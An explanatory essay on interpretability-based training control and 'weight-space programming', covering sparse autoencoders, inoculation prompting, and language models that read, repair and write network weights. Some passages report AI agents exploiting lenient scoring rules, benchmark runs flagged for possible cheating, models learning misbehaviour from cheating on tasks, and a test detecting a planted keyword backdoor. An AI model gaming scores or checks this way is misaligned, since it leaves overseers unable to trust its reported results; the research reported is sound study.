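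Goodfire also names gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, as an inspiration. An engineer labels the training data and uses a mask to control which weights each part of the data can change. For example, she could let pirate texts change only one group of neurons and remove those neurons after training. The method does not oppose gradient descent, because the network can still learn everything in the data, but it confines some of that learning to a place where the engineer can delete it.

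The engineer chooses the location in advance, so she does not have to discover how the network represents pirates. But she has to label the data, and she may lose any useful skills the network learned in the same neurons. In McGrath's example, a mask for whole texts would put the arithmetic in the same place as the pirate speech. She would need to label individual words, and even then some words might teach both.

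### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well different methods can make a language model express a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders, which are used to label features, were not competitive with simple baselines. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* also describes prompting as effective and requiring very few resources, but warns that it may not work on a model with a strong tendency to behave differently.

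AxBench mainly tests control of a finished model, so it does not show that features are useless during training. Choosing what a model learns requires detecting concepts reliably, which makes Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data more relevant. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and required little compute. After this and related work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) also cites research at Anthropic in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

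Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same in situations where sparse autoencoders should have an advantage, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising early results repeatedly misled them, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried harder to find a good baseline.

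*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one reason. It tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with some components fixed at random values scored as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network uses.

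This is a serious problem for the pirate example, which relies on a sparse autoencoder to list everything a text would teach. If the list omits most of the features, a developer can remove every pirate feature on it and still leave some of the pirate lesson in the update. McGrath himself thinks separate features are often the wrong units. Models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle, but an autoencoder may treat them as unrelated features. A developer who wanted to change how a model handles days would then have to adjust each day separately, as it appeared in the training data.

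The negative results do not weaken the hallucination experiment in the same way, because Prasad and colleagues used probes, which did best in Google DeepMind's comparison. But a probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. Goodfire wants to discover lessons in the data that nobody expected, which requires a much better list of features than current autoencoders provide.

### Better data and better prompts

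McGrath concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as generating arithmetic solutions without pirate speech or training the model on pairs of answers to prefer plain English. He replies that intentional design would work on each example during training and need no additional data. This is an advantage only if inspecting and editing the updates takes less work than rewriting the texts, and he gives no figures for either.

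Deleting the bad examples takes even less work, but it often removes too much. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that when wanted and unwanted behaviour occur in the same examples, filtering throws away useful training data and may leave very little. In the pirate example, it would leave nothing. Rewriting the examples avoids this because a language model can change the style and keep the arithmetic.

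Riché's group used this kind of data as its standard for success. In one set-up, the original data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, which the researchers had translated into French. They also had GPT-4.1 write harmless French answers, and treated a model trained on these as close to ideal. Anyone who can produce such data has little need for steering. Internal methods are more useful when nobody can describe the unwanted behaviour well enough to rewrite the data without it, or when the model generates its own training data through reinforcement learning, so there is no fixed set of texts to clean.

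Inoculation prompting also works during reinforcement learning and takes almost no extra work. Riché and colleagues report that Anthropic used it in training for commercial models, where it reduced the broader misbehaviour that models learn from cheating on tasks by 75 to 90 per cent. Its main weakness is that the unwanted behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Even the instruction "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" can bring it back. In most of Samyani's experiments, this problem seems smaller with preventative steering. That is a practical reason to use a vector even when a prompt does equally well on ordinary tests.

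Good data on hallucinations is expensive because someone has to check each claim. The probes are useful here because they let Prasad and colleagues reuse a limited number of Gemini's verdicts throughout training. Their cost estimate does not show whether this was the best use of the verdicts. A developer could also train Gemma directly on answers that Gemini had corrected, without using activations. To find out how much the internals contributed, researchers would need to give both methods the same labels and budget, then compare how often the resulting models hallucinate with no probes running.

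## When AI systems do the analysis and the design

In most of the work described so far, people found the mechanism or chose the change, even when a program did part of the searching. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose language model could do both on small networks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a network's weights as rows of numbers and asked what the network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming because the language model sets the weights itself, without gradient descent.

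Their results raise the question of who needs to understand a network. An engineer who wants better performance could benefit from an agent's analysis without understanding it herself. The network could improve without anyone understanding it, and whether anyone does may vary from one network to another.

### Writing a network for Breakout

Takehi's group asked Astra to write networks for three miniature Atari games. Astra had the rules and source code, and it had to give all the weights in a single reply without running anything. For comparison, the group trained networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the scores:

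| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra's networks beat the networks trained for less time on all three games, but beat those trained for longer only on Breakout. The PPO training was probably also badly tuned. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which tuned PPO scored about 679 on Breakout, though that research may have scored the game differently.

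Goworek's group, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the Breakout test three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was reproducing an existing network, the group also asked it for networks to play the game with left and right swapped or the board upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either, so Astra must have worked from the code it was given.

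The Breakout network from the original post has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Its first layer calculates where the ball will land, and its second layer moves the paddle there. Many of the second layer's weights are in the hundreds, so almost any difference between the paddle's position and the landing point turns a neuron fully on or off, like an "if" statement.

Goworek and colleagues tested this comparison by asking Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of the networks into Python without being able to run it. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks, even though they are central to the game.

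A Python program is a better choice than a network for someone who only wants to play Breakout. Every model Goworek's group tested wrote programs that scored higher than its networks, and Astra's networks scored only half to two thirds as high as its programs. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, could already write a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored about 31. The newer models improved at translating a strategy into weights rather than at finding one.

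Neural networks are more useful for tasks that nobody can write a program for, so the researchers also asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops and matched them against several drawn versions of each digit. Its networks classified 50 per cent of images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and ordinary training gives 97. Astra did poorly on this task, and human programmers cannot write the weights for tasks of this kind either.

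*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested whether training could improve networks that language models had written for unpublished games. A single standard PPO update removed most of one network's success, even when the language model had made the network's weights robust to noise. The written networks outperformed networks of the same design that had learned from a few levels, because the language models could read the rules of the game. But the written networks did no better than Python programs by the same language models.

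### Reading networks that nobody designed

Trained networks are harder to read because nobody designed them around a program, but Astra correctly named the game for each of the four game-playing networks in the original post. In the London replication, it was right 12 times out of 12, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

However, much of the answer is visible in the first layer, where each weight corresponds to one square of the board and one kind of object. If an object never appeared on a square during training, the weights for that object on that square keep their small starting values. A simple heatmap can therefore show a person where the paddle moved or where a maze's corridors were.

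Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games to see whether Astra could find more than a game's layout. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to one of nine holes and hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In an earlier network that used only six of the holes, it had found exactly those six, so it was clearly reading the weights. But it identified locations more reliably than the effects of actions, and an engineer would need to know both to improve the player.

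Kundu found similarly mixed results when Claude Opus 5.5 analyzed three small language models, which had been trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. In all 15 attempts, Claude correctly identified an attention head that copies earlier text, but it answered "English" every time it was asked what language the model had learned.

In the original post, Astra found such copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, the method Elhage and Nanda's group had published in 2021, though nobody had mentioned this method to it. Nanda called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks the ability probably emerged only because the model had learned from earlier experiments led by people. If he is right, human research on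 circuits has already contributed to automated analysis, even where it did not directly improve a network.

### Where the mathematics gain came from

The most widely reported result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. Takehi's group let Astra run the model a limited number of times on practice problems and then change its weights. Astra changed 131,072 of them, or 0.016 per cent, and the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

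The original model often repeated itself, and on 93 per cent of the problems it reached the length limit before finishing its answer. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that two layers were adding to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction. After that, 33 per cent of answers reached the limit.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude. Claude raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent but changed different weights. It adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. It also shrank the scores of all possible next tokens, which makes the model's choices more random and the model more likely to break out of a loop. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, for example, the model picks the first 88 per cent of the time. Halving both scores lowers this to 73 per cent.

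Making the choices more random alone raised the score to about 21 or 22 per cent, roughly a third of the gain. An engineer can get this part of the gain without editing any weights by raising the temperature, an ordinary setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Astra's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

The agents' edits to Qwen removed a fault that had been hiding a skill the model already had, and did not teach it any mathematics. The improvement was still large for such a small change. Both agents also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, but neither succeeded.

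Astra and Claude attributed the fault to different parts of the network, and both repairs worked, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was complete. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents repaired a network whose answers changed when the input included one extra, very low-energy particle. None of their edits acted mainly on what the researchers' own analysis had identified as the main component reading that signal.

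Agents can also make a model's existing skill easier to use. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave agents 16 examples of a task and asked them to edit a language model so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt. The paper reports that, on six tasks, the results were comparable to fine-tuning. But the edits were meant to store in the weights what the model can already learn from its prompt, which is easier than adding a skill the model lacks even when it is given examples.

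### Scores on a wider set of tasks

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested agents on 42 tasks, with networks ranging from about 2,000 weights to 7 billion. They restricted how often an agent could run a network, so that it could not find an edit just by trying many. Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

where G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, D is the damage to other abilities, u is the relative size of the edit and c is the share of the computing budget used. Suppose an agent achieves 60 per cent of the possible improvement but lowers the model's other scores by 10 per cent. The damage multiplies the score by 0.8, which leaves 0.48. Using the whole budget for edits and for computation would reduce it further, to 0.39.

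| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks only) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from zero | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The agents did best at reading small networks and at writing networks that control something simple, such as a game player. Larger models were much better at writing networks. Anthropic's smallest current model scored 0.369 on these tasks, its middle one 0.569, and Opus 0.829.

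Repairing language models was much harder. Marasini and colleagues report that no agent's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. Four of the tasks were to stop a model from repeating itself, as in the Qwen experiment. Opus scored above zero on three of these, the middle Claude model on one, and the other two models that tried them on none. Reproducing Takehi's result is therefore possible but far from routine.

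In the tasks on impossible edits, an agent must decide whether a model has a hidden skill that an edit could release or lacks the skill. All three Claude models scored about 0.49, no better than guessing. An agent that cannot tell these cases apart may spend a long time editing a model that needs training instead.

These scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that their automatic checks flagged as possible cheating, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. The checks flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38. Half of the benchmark's reference solutions use information that the agents did not have, so a low score on those tasks may mean that no one could have found the answer from the weights alone.

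### Adding new skills to a language model

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, reports that an agent can add skills a language model does not have. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5 working through Anthropic's coding tool, designs new attention heads and neurons and inserts them into the model's existing layers. A gate controls when they act:

h ← h + g(h) · m

where h is the residual stream, m is the output of the new parts and g is the gate. Suppose a detector for a certain kind of question gives 5 on those questions and at most 0.3 on other text. The gate ReLU(x − 1) then gives 4 on the questions and exactly 0 everywhere else, so the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

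The agent did not use backpropagation, which computes the gradients for gradient descent, or fit any weights to the correct answers. It could run the model 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time, and only on practice problems. It could also ask for accuracy on a hidden validation set, but each request used one of the 50 runs. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the final test and the criteria for success before the experiments began.

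One task was multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, almost never gets long multiplications right, even when it writes out its working. The agent practised on numbers of up to six digits. On the final test, all five of its modules for Qwen multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without a mistake.

The other tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Rivadeneira Quintero combined modules for six of its 24 subtasks in one model, and Qwen's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05. Qwen2.5-7B, which is more than four times as large, scores about 35.

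The comparison with the larger model is easy to misread because the model's entire gain came from six of the 24 subtasks. Its results on the other 18 did not change, so it did not become a better reasoner in general. The benchmark sets guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100, then averages over the subtasks, so raising one subtask from guessing to perfect adds about 4.2 points. The modules added 21.1 points, and perfect scores on all six would have added 21.4.

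Rivadeneira Quintero also trained the model in the ordinary way, using LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. It saw as many practice examples as the agent could have run. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen:

| Task | Written modules | Written modules, reworded questions | LoRA | LoRA, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking three swapped objects | 99.1 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 48.4 |
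| Tracking seven swapped objects | 99.2 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 28.5 |
| Who is telling the truth | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.8 |
| Following directions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| True-or-false expressions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Long multiplication | 100.0 | not tested | 1.3 | not tested |

On most of the original question forms, training did nearly as well as writing modules. The written modules did clearly better on longer multiplications and reworded questions, where knowing the algorithm helps most. The table leaves out three sessions, on the directions and true-or-false tasks, that reached a 12-hour limit without producing a module.

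The rewording test was easier for the modules than it looks. After an earlier module for tracking objects did little better than guessing on reworded questions, Rivadeneira Quintero described the kinds of rewording, though not the actual questions, in the manual for later agents. Even so, the combined Gemma model got only 78 per cent of the reworded direction questions right.

The agents also had help with the designs. For multiplication, tracking objects and working out who is telling the truth, the manual included algorithms and methods that had worked in earlier sessions, so the experiment tested whether an agent could turn a known design into working weights. The agents designed the circuits themselves for only two tasks, following directions and evaluating true-or-false expressions.

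All the modules depend on a fixed question format. For example, one addition module first checks that the word "Reply" is at a particular distance from the start of the answer. A similar question in another format may not activate the module, or may activate it by mistake. The addition modules can also fail on long carries, when the digits in each of five to eight neighbouring columns add up to 9. Random test problems rarely contain such carries.

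A calculator would avoid these problems. For Qwen, Rivadeneira Quintero found that even perfect addition and subtraction would raise the score on a set of hard word problems only from 23.5 to 28.25 per cent. The work is a preprint by one author, who has not yet released the code. Three of the five multiplication modules for Qwen failed on an example when he ran them on a laptop's graphics chip instead of the type of chip used in the test. The results are the best evidence so far that agents can write new skills into a language model, but others still need to reproduce them.

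### Whether a person understands what an agent built

A person can understand Astra's Breakout network unusually well. Someone who reads the Python translation can predict every move, explain it, and see why the network ignores the bricks. With enough patience, she could also recreate the weights from the program. The translations took four to six minutes, whereas people needed about a day for each circuit they worked out in OpenAI's sparse models.

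The modules inside Qwen are harder to check. One for multiplication has 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons across 12 layers. A person can follow the algorithm in the agent's report and read the code that produced the weights, but this takes a lot of work. Rivadeneira Quintero had a separate agent trace the origin of each weight, but left it to future research to compare the finished circuits with the agents' explanations of them. Nobody has yet tested these explanations as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues tested theirs for modular addition.

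*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) says written weights have the advantage that a person can trace them back to readable text. They do, but this also reflects their limits, because agents write readable networks by starting from a program or a list of facts, and they do poorly when they have neither. The digit network's detectors for strokes and loops are easy to understand, but the network is far less accurate than a trained one.

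Agents can also design an architecture and leave the weights to training. Ganesan's Infinity Machine, the system behind the five-parameter adder, tried this with a language model of up to 20 million weights. It closed 24 per cent of the gap between its starting point and the older model GPT-2. The agents kept notebooks of what they tried, so a person can find out why they chose a design. The notebooks don't show what the trained weights do, so those weights are no easier to understand than the weights of a network that people designed.

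### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Networks may also learn things that no person has thought of, and people may not be able to understand them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in chess, using DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero. They looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept the ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the network.

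Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, with gains of between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each round had about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain was about one more correct answer. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

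The experiment is small, but it suggests that people can learn something new from a network's internals. The grandmasters learned from examples of good moves, not from an explanation of the weights, and came to play a little more like AlphaZero. Nobody tested whether what they learned could help build a stronger chess program.

### Bottleneck or cheap analysis

If agents can propose, build and test designs by themselves, waiting for a person to understand each one will slow them down. Ganesan applied the Infinity Machine to 14 problems in six days for about $180 in model usage, including $4.15 for the adder. Nobody had to explain why a design worked before the system could try the next one. Sutton's argument is about the knowledge people build into a system, and this reasoning extends it to human understanding of what the system produces.

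People were still needed in the same project. Ganesan reports that his manual changes were decisive for several results. Agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within a single round. Parameter counts are easy to exploit this way, as the supposed one-parameter adder showed. In one run without human involvement, an agent wrote a score that rewarded the wrong direction, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. Somebody therefore has to understand what the score measures, even if people may not need to understand every weight.

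Agents could also reduce the money and time needed to understand networks. Kundu's ten experiments cost $83.38 in total. Goworek and colleagues point out that an agent could inspect the millions of features that sparse autoencoders find, which would be useful even if the agent did the work no better than a person. The objection that analysis takes time away from scaling is weaker if an agent can do the analysis in a few minutes.

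However, agents also make trial and error cheaper. Which approach benefits more probably depends on the cost of each trial. If a training run costs a few cents, trying a hundred designs is likely to be quicker than explaining one. Goworek's group even suspects that running a frontier model to write a small network may cost more than training the network. But if a run costs millions, an agent's analysis could save more than it costs by ruling out one bad design.

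An AI system's analysis is useful only if someone can tell when it is wrong. Goworek and colleagues corrupted one of two small language models so that a certain keyword would make it write gibberish, then asked Astra which one they had corrupted. When they had added the corruption after the main training, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 attempts, but it mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing too early, and it never found the keyword. With the Breakout network, by contrast, researchers could compare the Python translation with the network on tens of thousands of game states. With a test like that, an engineer can safely use an analysis without following it line by line.
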